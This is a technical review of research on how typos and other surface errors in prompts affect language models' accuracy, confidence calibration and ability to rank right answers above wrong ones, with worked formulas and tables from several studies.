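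Zhao and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models did better on clean questions but often lost as many points to typos as the base models, or more. For example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on MGSM at a typo rate of 40%. This is evidence that instruction tuning does not protect against typos. The larger losses do not show that it makes models worse at reading typos, because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and corrupted questions either.

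*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in French. When keyboard typos were added to 10% of the words in multiple-choice questions from seven tasks, the accuracy of six models fell by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Removing accents from 10% of the words lowered accuracy less. Human reviewers checked a sample of the questions to make sure the answers were still correct.

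These typos were milder than those of Zhu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues protected numbers, first letters and words of fewer than four letters, and rejected any typo that produced another common word. Their models also picked an option without writing out any steps. Under these conditions, maths was not especially sensitive to typos. The three Qwen models and the smallest Gemma lost on average about 2 points on maths and about 4 on guessing the star rating of a product review. With 160 questions per task, that difference could easily be due to chance, but a loss as large as the 24-point loss from swaps on GSM8K would have been obvious.

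### Which Japanese errors matter

Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models on three Japanese multiple-choice quizzes. Only two of their five error types lowered average accuracy by more than half a point.

| Error | Mean accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | |
| Wrong key while typing in Roman letters | 54.2% | −6.7 |
| Two letters swapped while typing in Roman letters | 56.2% | −4.7 |
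| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% | −0.4 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% | 0 |
| Wide letters or digits | 61.0% | +0.1 |

The two harmful errors, wrong keys and swaps, can turn a whole word into nonsense. They reduced accuracy most on JCommonsenseQA, a quiz of everyday knowledge, where the mean fell from 84.7% to 73.0% with wrong keys and to 73.8% with swaps.

The models could often rely on context when a word was replaced by one with the same sound but another meaning, even though this looks like a more serious error. In a question about Nintendo controllers, the replacement changed "as of 2024" to "2024 original sin", and the model still answered correctly.

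The three near-zero results probably understate the loss of accuracy, because many questions contained nothing for these operators to change. On JCommonsenseQA, seven of the eleven models had the same score with wide letters and digits as on clean text. If an error altered only one question in ten and lowered accuracy on those questions by 7 points, the average over all questions would fall by 0.7 points. Measuring accuracy on only the altered questions would show whether these errors are harmless.

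### Broken-up tokens and diverted attention

Zhu and colleagues argue that typos reduce accuracy by breaking familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces. Among 4,160 answers that were right on clean text, the degree of break-up predicted which ones would become wrong better than the change in prompt length did. But they also found that simulated scanner errors broke up more tokens than swaps did and lowered a larger Llama model's GSM8K score by only 4 points, compared with 16 for swaps.

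Another way to test the idea is to split words into different tokens without changing the spelling. For example, most tokenizers normally encode "probable" as a single token, but they can also encode it as "prob" and "able". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when words were split randomly, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Unfamiliar splits alone therefore seem to do limited damage on most tasks.

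Programming may be an exception. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model failed more often on programming tasks that were spelt correctly but split into tokens in an unusual way than on misspelt ones. They also point out that a typo can change the cues a word provides, or even its meaning, as well as its tokens.

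Zhu and colleagues looked for the effect of typos in the models' attention. For each token it processes, a model gives weights to the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. The diversion ratio is the share of all this weight that goes to corrupted tokens:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in K}A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $K$ is the set of corrupted tokens and $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The ratio is averaged over the model's layers. It ranged from 0.10 in Llama to 0.31 in Qwen with 10% swaps, and stayed below 0.025 with filler. Corrupted tokens often received a larger share of the weight than their share of the prompt's tokens.

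These measurements show that typos change where a model takes its information from, but not that this change causes the wrong answers. Llama and Qwen both lost about 28 points on GSM8K with swaps, although Qwen's diversion ratio was three times Llama's. Llama lost far more points on GSM8K than on BoolQ, although its ratio was lower on GSM8K.

Interventions give better evidence about causes. Zhu and colleagues ran the models on corrupted GSM8K problems while replacing the attention pattern, the tokens' internal representations, or both with those from the clean problem. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each replacement recovered. A negative figure means the replacement lowered accuracy further.

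| Copied from the clean problem | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token representations | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Each figure comes from only 100 problems, and Qwen's are especially uncertain because it had lost only 14 points before correction. Still, correcting the attention alone helped none of the models, and correcting both helped three of the four. A model therefore needs to attend to the damaged words to work out what they were meant to be, even if they also distract it.

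Correcting the text beforehand did not work reliably either. A spellchecker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard noise on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it made results worse on text with swaps. When Llama rewrote the BoolQ questions before answering, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it changed parts of the passage it needed to answer them.

### Random typos and typos chosen to cause failure

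Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for typos that would make the model fail, whereas all the results above come from typos placed without regard to this. Their program repeatedly picks words that are important to the question, tries different typos in them and keeps the edit most likely to produce a wrong answer.

Let $y(e)$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly after the edit $e$, and 0 if it does not. A test with random typos estimates the average of $y(e)$ over possible edits, while a search tries to find the minimum. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the one-typo versions of every question. Random typos will give an accuracy of 95%. A search that tries 20 random versions of each question and keeps any failure will give $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. A search through every version will give 0%.

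It makes no sense to compare or average these figures, even though the model and the number of typos are the same in all three cases. The result of a search also depends on how many attempts it makes. It helps in judging what an attacker could do, but it does not show how often ordinary typing will cause a wrong answer.

Gan and colleagues also tested harmful typos, found by searching on open models, on larger, closed models, whose accuracy fell as well. The search didn't select these typos for their effect on the closed models, but it still targeted important words, so the losses don't measure the effect of random typing errors either.

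## Measuring whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Studies of corrupted text often report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not mean confidence, which readers can usually estimate from the other two. In the studies below, confidence sometimes falls about half as much as accuracy and sometimes hardly changes.

### Working out mean confidence from published figures

The overconfidence gap is the same sum over bins as the ECE, but without the absolute values:

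$$G=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_b)-\text{acc}(B_b)\bigr) $$

Let $O$ be the total contribution of the overconfident bins and $U$ that of the underconfident ones, both written as positive numbers. Then $G = O - U$ and $\text{ECE} = O + U$, so

$$G = \text{ECE} - 2U$$

Since $U$ cannot be negative, the gap is never larger than the ECE. By the same argument it is never below −ECE, so mean confidence always lies within one ECE of accuracy:

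$$\text{acc}-\text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{conf} \;\le\; \text{acc}+\text{ECE}$$

If every bin is overconfident, $U$ is zero and mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For example, a model that gets 70% right with an ECE of 0.20 has a mean confidence of 90%. If a few bins are underconfident, accuracy plus ECE slightly overestimates mean confidence. If 5% of the answers are in a bin that is 6 points underconfident, $U$ is 0.003 and the estimate is 0.6 points too high.

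ECE alone does not show whether confidence falls as much as accuracy. Suppose a model is 5 points underconfident in every bin on clean text and 5 points overconfident in every bin on corrupted text. Its ECE is 0.05 both times, even though confidence minus accuracy has risen by 10 points.

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even as the model becomes overconfident on some answers. In the French tests by Yu and colleagues, missing apostrophes, missing accents and typos together lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 78.4% to 77.1% and its ECE from 0.065 to 0.060. But for answers with a confidence between 40% and 50%, accuracy dropped from 51% to 34% while mean confidence stayed near 46%, so the model went from 5 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident in that range.

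### Classifiers: confidence falls, but late

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues has the most detailed figures by severity. Their BERT classifier, which sorts Twitter messages into six emotions, is now mainly of historical interest. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by adding the published ECE to the published accuracy.

| Letter noise | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
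|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 0.020 | 95.1% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 93.4% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 89.8% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 80.7% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 0.321 | 69.4% |
| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 61.3% |

The estimate assumes that BERT was overconfident in every bin. That is probably close to the truth, because lowering all its confidences slightly reduced the ECE at every noise level. The entropy of its predictions also rose with the noise, as we would expect if confidence was falling, since entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels.

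Over the whole range of noise, BERT's accuracy fell by 62 points and its confidence by 34, about 55% as much. Most of the drop in confidence came at higher noise levels. The first 10% of noise lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and confidence by only 1.7, whereas between 40% and 50% noise, confidence fell faster than accuracy. BERT's confidence therefore responded least to light noise, the kind most like everyday typing.

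Classifying emotions was also the hardest of the study's three tasks. Averaged over all types and levels of noise, BERT's ECE was 0.217 on this task, 0.133 on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.083 on sorting news by topic.

In the French tests, confidence followed accuracy more closely in more recent models, but the errors in the text were much milder. For the three Gemma models, which were clearly overconfident on clean text, the same calculation shows that confidence and accuracy fell by similar amounts, 0.4 to 1.1 points for confidence and 0.6 to 1.3 for accuracy. However, none of these accuracy losses was statistically significant, and the figures combine typos with missing accents and apostrophes, which did less harm. They are weak evidence of how these models' confidence would change if their accuracy fell by 20 points.

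### A reasoning model: confidence hardly moves

In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. They corrupted 30% of the words with one random letter edit each and left the numbers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.358.

Mean confidence, calculated from the figures, was 95.4% on the clean problems and 94.9% on the corrupted ones. Accuracy fell by 26.6 percentage points and confidence by about half a point.

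The ECE varied greatly with the kind of typo. Again on GSM8K with 30% of words changed, it was 0.149 for swapped letters, 0.181 for deleted letters, 0.490 for inserted characters and 0.557 for replaced ones. The inserted and replaced characters included digits and symbols, as in "s9rint" for "sprint" and "How$" for "How". A stray digit may be especially harmful in a maths problem, and few people type one in the middle of a word. The four figures average 0.34, close to the 0.358 in the main test, so the main result probably combines severe overconfidence on odd-looking errors with a much smaller problem on ordinary slips.

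### Why reasoning can hide the effect of a typo

Comparing BERT at 50% noise with DeepSeek at 30% exaggerates the difference between them. At 20% noise, BERT had lost 25.4 points of accuracy, nearly as much as DeepSeek lost. BERT's confidence had fallen by 5.4 points, compared with 0.5 for DeepSeek, though both models were far too confident.

A likely reason is that BERT computes its probabilities directly from the corrupted message. If the noise damages the word "sad", the evidence for sadness weakens and the probabilities tend to spread over the other emotions. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, usually in correctly spelt text, and then gives an answer that follows from it. *DisCal* scores only the tokens of that final answer.

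Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for one possible chain of reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The model's overall chance of giving answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A typo mostly affects $P(r \mid x)$, the chance that the model writes a particular chain of reasoning $r$ given the input $x$. The token score is $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the one chain the model wrote (or the geometric mean of the token probabilities, if the answer has several tokens). Suppose a typo leaves a model with a 60% chance of reading "half" and a 40% chance of reading "all", and each reading leads to a definite answer. The token score will then be near 100% in every run, but only about 60% of runs will give the more common answer.

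An example in *DisCal* shows this gap between the two scores. The question contains four typos and asks what percentage more likely one dice result is than another. The model answered 25% with a token confidence of 0.9995, but only three of its five runs gave that answer. The other two gave 100%.

The typos may not have caused the disagreement between runs, because the question is ambiguous even when spelled correctly. The two results have chances of 50% and 25%, so the first is 25 percentage points more likely, or 100% more likely in relative terms. The example is good evidence that token confidence doesn't reflect disagreement between runs, but measuring how much of that disagreement comes from the spelling would require further runs on the clean question.

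BERT and DeepSeek also differ in their training and were tested on different tasks, so comparing them does not prove that reasoning is responsible for the difference. A direct test would give one model the same corrupted questions with and without reasoning, and compare the change in confidence.

### Entropy, perplexity and sampling agreement

Even measures computed from the same probabilities can move in different directions. The entropy of the next token is

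$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over all the tokens that could come next. Perplexity looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote, and equals one divided by their geometric mean probability. A rise in either is supposed to mean less confidence.

If a model splits its probability equally between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 and the perplexity of the chosen answer is 2. If the chosen answer's probability then rises to 0.52 and the remaining 0.48 is spread evenly over eight other answers, perplexity falls to 1.92, which suggests slightly more confidence, but entropy rises to 1.69, which suggests much less.

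In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that two measures of uncertainty, entropy and perplexity, can move in opposite directions. They added one word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of each question and had the models answer in a single token. As the added words became more toxic, accuracy fell slightly and entropy rose on all three sets of questions. Perplexity fell slightly on two of the sets and showed no clear change on the third.

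Adding an insult is different from introducing a typo, and the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not significant when the models could answer freely. Still, a tester who recorded only perplexity would have concluded that the models became, if anything, more confident, even though their accuracy fell.

*DisCal* compares several measures on corrupted maths problems. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the DeepSeek model with 30% of words changed. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems.

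| Measure | SVAMP | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.267 | 0.358 | 0.472 |
| Token entropy, converted to a confidence | 0.113 | 0.249 | 0.253 |
| Sampling agreement, five runs | 0.088 | 0.141 | 0.282 |
| Stated confidence, after reviewing the answer | 0.237 | 0.316 | 0.253 |

Token probability is the worst measure on all three sets. The ranking of the other measures depends on the model and the task. On AIME, for example, Skywork-7B, another reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.162 with stated confidence and 0.342 with sampling agreement.

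These figures do not show which measure responds to typos, because the comparison has no baseline on clean text. The measures also apply to different answers. Sampling agreement applies to the most common of the five answers, which is often more accurate than the answer from a single run, so some of its advantage may come from better answers.

Separate evidence suggests that agreement among sampled answers does fall as more words are changed. In *DisCal*, the average entropy of the five answers to a GSM8K problem rose from 0.24 with 10% of words changed to 0.42 with 30%. This entropy is 0 if all five answers agree, 0.50 if one differs from the other four, and 1.61 if all five are different. These values correspond to an average agreement of 85% to 90% with 10% of words changed and 75% to 83% with 30%, depending on how the answers split.

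So agreement fell, but without the accuracy at each of these two levels it's impossible to tell whether it fell far enough. The number of runs also limits how low agreement can go. Both *DisCal* and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measure agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so with five runs it is at least 20%, even if every answer is different.

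### Stated confidence under typos

No published study seems to report both mean stated confidence and accuracy on clean questions and on randomly misspelt versions of them, though three come close.

*DisCal* reports stated confidence on randomly misspelt problems, but not on the correctly spelt versions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested both. They made one or two random letter edits per question and tried 19 confidence measures, including stated confidence, on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. However, they report only how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones. That score might hardly change if typos lowered accuracy by ten points and every stated confidence stayed at around 90%.

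The third study, Obadinma and Zhu's *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), searched for typos that would make a model state lower confidence. On TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, the typos lowered Llama-3-8B's mean stated confidence from 87.1% to 80.8%. They also changed its answers to 73% of the questions it had originally got right. GPT-3.5-turbo's mean stated confidence fell from 94.4% to 93.4%, and a third of its originally correct answers changed.

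Random typos of the same kind and number would probably lower stated confidence by less, because the search kept the ones that lowered it most. As with any search for harmful typos, the share of answers that changed doesn't show how often ordinary typos would change them. But if typos chosen to lower confidence reduced the average by only one to six points, stated confidence is unlikely to fall by 20 points when random typos lower a model's accuracy by 20 points.

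Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the spelling. On typo-free questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3-8B's mean stated confidence was 43.2% when it answered directly and 92.4% when it reasoned step by step first. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that stated confidence was steadier when the request for an answer was reworded (robustness score 0.986) than when the request for a confidence was reworded (0.913). A test of typos therefore needs to use the same correctly spelt request for confidence with the clean and misspelt versions of each question.

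### How the choice of measure can change the verdict

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) varied the wording of prompts rather than their spelling, but their results matter for any test of confidence. They focused on five small models and recorded both token probability and stated confidence on the same questions.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options, mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than mean token-probability confidence. Llama-3.2-3B got 22.7% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.085 with token probability, which is fairly good, and 0.625 with stated confidence, which is very poor. On easier tasks the difference was usually small and sometimes reversed. A tester could therefore call the same model well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the measure and the difficulty of the questions.

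Even "token probability" has more than one meaning on a multiple-choice question. The raw version is the probability of the chosen letter, $P(\ell^*)$. The normalised version divides this by the total probability of all the valid letters:

$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell)}$$

Switching between the raw and normalised versions changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, where the ECE was 0.891 with the raw version and 0.066 with the normalised one.

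For corrupted text, this choice can determine the result. Suppose a misspelt question makes a model more likely to begin with a remark such as "You probably mean" instead of an answer letter. The next table gives invented probabilities for the model's first token.

| First token | Clean question | Corrupted question |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen letter | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Another valid letter | 0.08 | 0.06 |
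| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Raw confidence** | 72% | 54% |
| **Normalised confidence** | 90% | 90% |

If accuracy also falls by 18 points, raw confidence falls by the same amount, while normalised confidence does not change. Normalised confidence better measures how sure the model is about the options, because raw confidence also drops when the model is merely more likely to start with a comment. A tester should state which version they used and, ideally, report both.

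Remarks like these can also distort measured accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering science questions, scoring only the first character of each response gave a mean accuracy of 14%, while searching the same responses for the final answer gave 76%. If typos lead a model to comment on the spelling before it answers, first-character scoring will show a drop in accuracy that didn't happen, and the model will look overconfident.

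Models can also fail to give a readable confidence. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the film reviews. If a model omits its confidence more often on misspelt questions, the remaining answers may be the easier ones, and comparing averages between the clean and misspelt versions will be misleading. A study should calculate the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy using only questions with a readable confidence in both versions, and report how many confidence values are missing from each.

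## Checking whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score can be too high and still be useful. If it is 20 points too high on every misspelt question, a tester can subtract 20 points, and the answers with the highest scores will still be the most likely to be right. But if right and wrong answers get the same scores, no adjustment to the scores can separate them. A test on corrupted text therefore has to check whether right answers still score higher than wrong ones, as well as whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

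In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. Typos lower its accuracy but don't change its confidence.

| Questions | Share right at 90% | Share right at 60% | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Corrupted, order kept | 70% | 40% | 55% | +20 points | 0.65 |
| Corrupted, order lost | 55% | 55% | 55% | +20 points | 0.50 |

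The overconfidence gap is the same in both corrupted cases. If higher-scoring answers are still right more often, lowering the two scores to 70% and 40% makes the model calibrated, and someone who accepts only the higher-scoring half gets 70% right answers instead of 55%. If they are no longer right more often, calibrating the model means setting both scores to 55%, and accepting only the higher-scoring half still gives 55% right answers.

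Rescaling confidence scores with a strictly increasing function $g$ cannot restore their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC depends only on which of two scores is higher, and $g(c_1) > g(c_2)$ exactly when $c_1 > c_2$, so rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a measure of the accuracy that a bad order costs. Suppose a system accepts a fraction $k$ of the answers. Their ranking error is

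$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid A_k^{*}] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid A_k]$$

where $\eta(X)$ is the true chance that the answer to question $X$ is right, $A_k$ is the set that the confidence score selects, and $A_k^{*}$ is the set that a perfect ranking would select. If half the questions really have a 70% chance and half have a 40% chance, but the scores are unrelated to these chances, accepting half the answers costs 15 points of accuracy. In their experiments, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, improved calibration but not ranking.

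### How typos changed the order in four models

Yadav and colleagues tested both the level of confidence and how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones on misspelt maths problems. Two of their models, LLaDA 8B and DREAM 7B, are diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and repeatedly fill in those where their predicted tokens have the highest probabilities. The confidence score is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each recorded when the model filled in that token. They compared these models with LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which write from left to right.

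The noise was swapped letters, neighbouring-key errors, inserted letters or deleted words, at rates from 5% to 30%. Deleting a word can remove meaning, so it falls outside this report's definition of corrupted text. The main test swapped letters at a 15% rate in 400 GSM8K problems, each paired with its clean version. A separate set of 200 problems was used to fit corrections.

In this test, LLaDA's accuracy fell by 19 points, while its mean confidence fell by less than one. Its AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.575, and its right answers on the corrupted problems had a mean confidence only 0.22 points higher than its wrong ones. The table gives the results for all four models. Its last two columns show the percentage of wrong answers accepted when each model's threshold accepts 80% of all its answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, that percentage would be 80%.

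| Model | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | Wrong answers accepted, clean | Wrong answers accepted, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 0.666 | 0.575 | 74% | 78% |
| DREAM 7B | 0.565 | 0.540 | 72% | 78% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.741 | 0.628 | 55% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.624 | 0.612 | 72% | 76% |

Diffusion models and standard ones lost about the same amount of ranking ability on corrupted text. AUROC fell by about 0.06 on average for both types, and the largest fall, 0.113, was for LLaMA 3, a standard model. Yadav and colleagues conclude that diffusion models lose more, but their figures don't support this. The diffusion models ranked their answers worse than the standard models did on the corrupted problems, but the gap was almost the same on the clean ones. Each AUROC on corrupted text also has a margin of error of nearly 0.06, so the small falls for Qwen and DREAM could be due to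 chance.

LLaDA's headline AUROC of 0.575 is at the low end of the study's results. The average over four random draws of the swaps was 0.600. In smaller tests with 200 problems, AUROC was 0.613 with neighbouring-key errors and 0.652 with inserted letters. At the 30% swap rate it was 0.671, slightly higher than on clean text. So confidence does not get steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the text becomes more corrupted, and testing at a single severity can easily give a misleading result.

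The swaps could also change numbers. Yadav and colleagues write in their list of limitations that the noise left numbers intact, but report in the appendix that only 46% of the corrupted problems kept all their numbers. Some of the accuracy loss is therefore probably an artefact of these changes. Changed numbers don't explain why confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly, since AUROC was 0.550 on the problems with intact numbers and 0.564 on the rest.

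A repeat of the test used human misspellings from a list of common errors on Wikipedia, which changed about 16% of the words and none of the numbers. LLaDA's AUROC was 0.633, an apparently milder fall from the clean 0.666, but the clean figure is not a safe baseline here because some other setting probably differed between the two tests. LLaDA's accuracy on the misspelt problems was 76.5%, about 20 points higher than on the clean problems in the main test, and misspellings cannot plausibly help that much.

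### How much order a model loses if its confidence does not react

A simple calculation shows what to expect if typos turn some right answers into wrong ones at random and leave every confidence score as it was. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean text, $A_0$ the clean AUROC, and $\delta$ the share of all answers that change from right to wrong. The new wrong answers have, on average, the same confidence as the right answers that remain, so comparing the two kinds is a coin toss. The AUROC becomes

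$$A_\delta = \frac{(1-a)\,A_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta}{(1-a) + \delta}$$

For LLaDA, $a$ is 0.56, $A_0$ is 0.666 and $\delta$ is about 0.187, which gives an AUROC of 0.616. The measured value was 0.575 in the main test and 0.600 on average over the four draws. A confidence score that doesn't respond to the typos would therefore account for more than half of the loss in AUROC, and perhaps all of it. We don't need to assume that the typos also scramble the scores of the answers they leave unchanged.

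The formula also helps explain a result that seems to contradict this one. Bakman and colleagues found that most of their confidence measures ranked answers about as well on misspelt questions as on clean ones, and GSM8K was one of their two tasks. But they made only one or two letter edits per question, while swaps in 15% of the words affect roughly seven words in a typical GSM8K problem. If such light noise had turned only 3% of LLaDA's answers from right to wrong, the formula predicts that AUROC would have fallen from 0.666 to 0.655, which would be very hard to detect with 1,000 questions.

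A tester can use the same formula as a reference point. If the AUROC is well above $A_\delta$, the model's confidence fell more on the answers that the typos made wrong than on the others, as a useful confidence score should.

### Information that does not reach the confidence score

LLaDA's confidence barely changed in response to typos, although they could be clearly detected from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Yadav and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, to tell corrupted problems from clean ones. Its AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.997 across several layers.

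A program with a dictionary could spot most swapped letters, so it is not very remarkable that a probe can too. A probe can also find information that the model never uses in writing its answer. Still, the result rules out one explanation for the steady confidence, that corrupted text looks the same as clean text by the time the model processes it.

Yadav and colleagues then tried temperature scaling, which lowered LLaDA's expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted problems from 0.610 to 0.133 but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.575. The original ECE equals the mean confidence of 98.2% minus the accuracy of 37.2% on these runs, so it came almost entirely from confidence being too high overall. The remaining 0.133 probably comes from a limit of the method. When applied to a single confidence above 50%, temperature scaling can lower it towards 50% but not past it, and 50% is still about 13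 points too high for a model that gets 37% right.

Temperature scaling also shows why counting "highly confident errors" is a poor way to compare models. On corrupted problems, LLaDA had a confidence above 95% on 99.2% of its wrong answers, while LLaMA 3 did on only 2.2%. Scaling cut LLaDA's figure to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked by confidence. Nearly all of the difference between the two models therefore came from where their scores lay on the confidence scale.

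Using the typo detector's output as the confidence score gave an ECE of 0.012, the lowest in the study, but an AUROC of 0.533. The test contained only corrupted problems, so a detector that works almost perfectly gives nearly the same output for all of them. Once fitted to the model's accuracy, that output becomes a confidence of about 37% for every answer.

### Good calibration from a score that does not depend on the answer

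*Calibration Is Not Enough* uses a simulation to show how well a score can do without any information about the answer. The simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has its own chance $p$ of getting a right answer, and the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One score gives all ten answers to a question the value $p$, whether they are right or wrong, and has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Another gives every answer 50%, and has an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

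The surprisingly high 0.83 follows from the set-up. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so the density of $p$ among them is $2p$. The share of wrong answers that come from questions with a chance below $p$ is $2p - p^2$. The probability that a right answer has the higher score is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so a score that reflects only how easy each question is can still have a high AUROC. *Calibration Is Not Enough* introduces a measure called sensitivity to detect such scores. Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, based on ten sampled answers to each question. Both simulated scores have a sensitivity of 0.

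Some methods in use come close to this. The next table gives averages over 11 models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), a probe that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Attention Score, computed from attention weights | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True), the probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

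Someone who looked only at ECE would choose the Attention Score, which is the worst of the four measures at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Token probability ranks them best, even though its ECE is by far the worst.

These tests used correctly spelt questions, but low sensitivity also matters when questions contain typos. If a model answers "What is the capital of Nigera?" with "Abuja" in some runs and "Niamey" in others, P(IK) gives both answers the same score. That score may be suitably low for an ambiguous question, but it can't show which reading the model chose or which answer fits the rest of the conversation.

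The simulation also shows that a score based only on the question can help rank answers to different questions. Yadav and colleagues mistakenly argue that it cannot, because the score is the same for every answer the model might give. Their argument holds for ten answers to one question, but their test compares single answers to 400 different questions, where such a score can in theory reach an AUROC of 0.83. In their own experiments, a probe that read only the corrupted problem ranked LLaDA's answers with an AUROC of 0.647, better than the model's confidence did. Their typo detector failed because the presence of typos is a poor indicator of how hard a problem is.

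### Reading correctness from the hidden states

If the confidence score has lost information about which answers are right, some of it may still be present inside the model. To find out, Yadav and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens into one vector $\bar{h}$ and trained a simple classifier on it:

$$r = \sigma(u^{\top}\bar{h} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights $u$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. The resulting score is called a readout. When fitted on the 200 separate corrupted problems, the readout had an AUROC of 0.665 for LLaDA, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence. That is about the same as the AUROC of the model's confidence on clean text. Of the half of the answers with the highest readout scores, 50.5% were right, compared with 42.5% of the half with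 the highest confidence.

The readout reached 0.720 when clean problems were added to the data used to fit it. With the same data, none of ten simpler signals, including answer length and the lowest token probability, got above 0.590. A probe that read only the corrupted problem reached 0.647, so much of the gain comes from recognising hard problems. The remaining 0.073 comes from also reading the answer, and its margin of error (0.032 to 0.115) excludes zero.

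The readout also raised LLaMA 3's score from 0.628 to 0.721 on corrupted problems, but by only 0.016 on clean ones, which could be chance. So LLaMA 3's hidden states carried information about correctness that its confidence mostly reflected on clean text but much less on corrupted text. Sampling more answers ranks them even better but takes more compute.

The readout is less dependable than these averages suggest. Yadav and colleagues repeated the test with four random draws of the letter swaps. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the readout gave a gain every time, with an average of 0.078. On GSM8K the average gain was 0.073, but in one draw the readout did worse than plain confidence, and the average's margin of error runs from −0.048 to 0.195. The readout helped on five of eleven tasks and gave no gain on the other six. On WinoGrande, where the model works out what a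 pronoun refers to, it lowered AUROC by 0.070.

A readout fitted on GSM8K also worked on other kinds and amounts of letter noise, but it was almost useless on ARC-Challenge until it was refitted on that benchmark. The readout seems to pick up something specific to each task rather than a general sign that an answer is right.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten autoregressive models. On a set of simple, correctly spelt statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos and other surface changes made the text less like ordinary writing. They retrained the probes on each altered version, so the fall means that true and false statements had become harder to separate inside the model, not just that the old probes no longer fitted.

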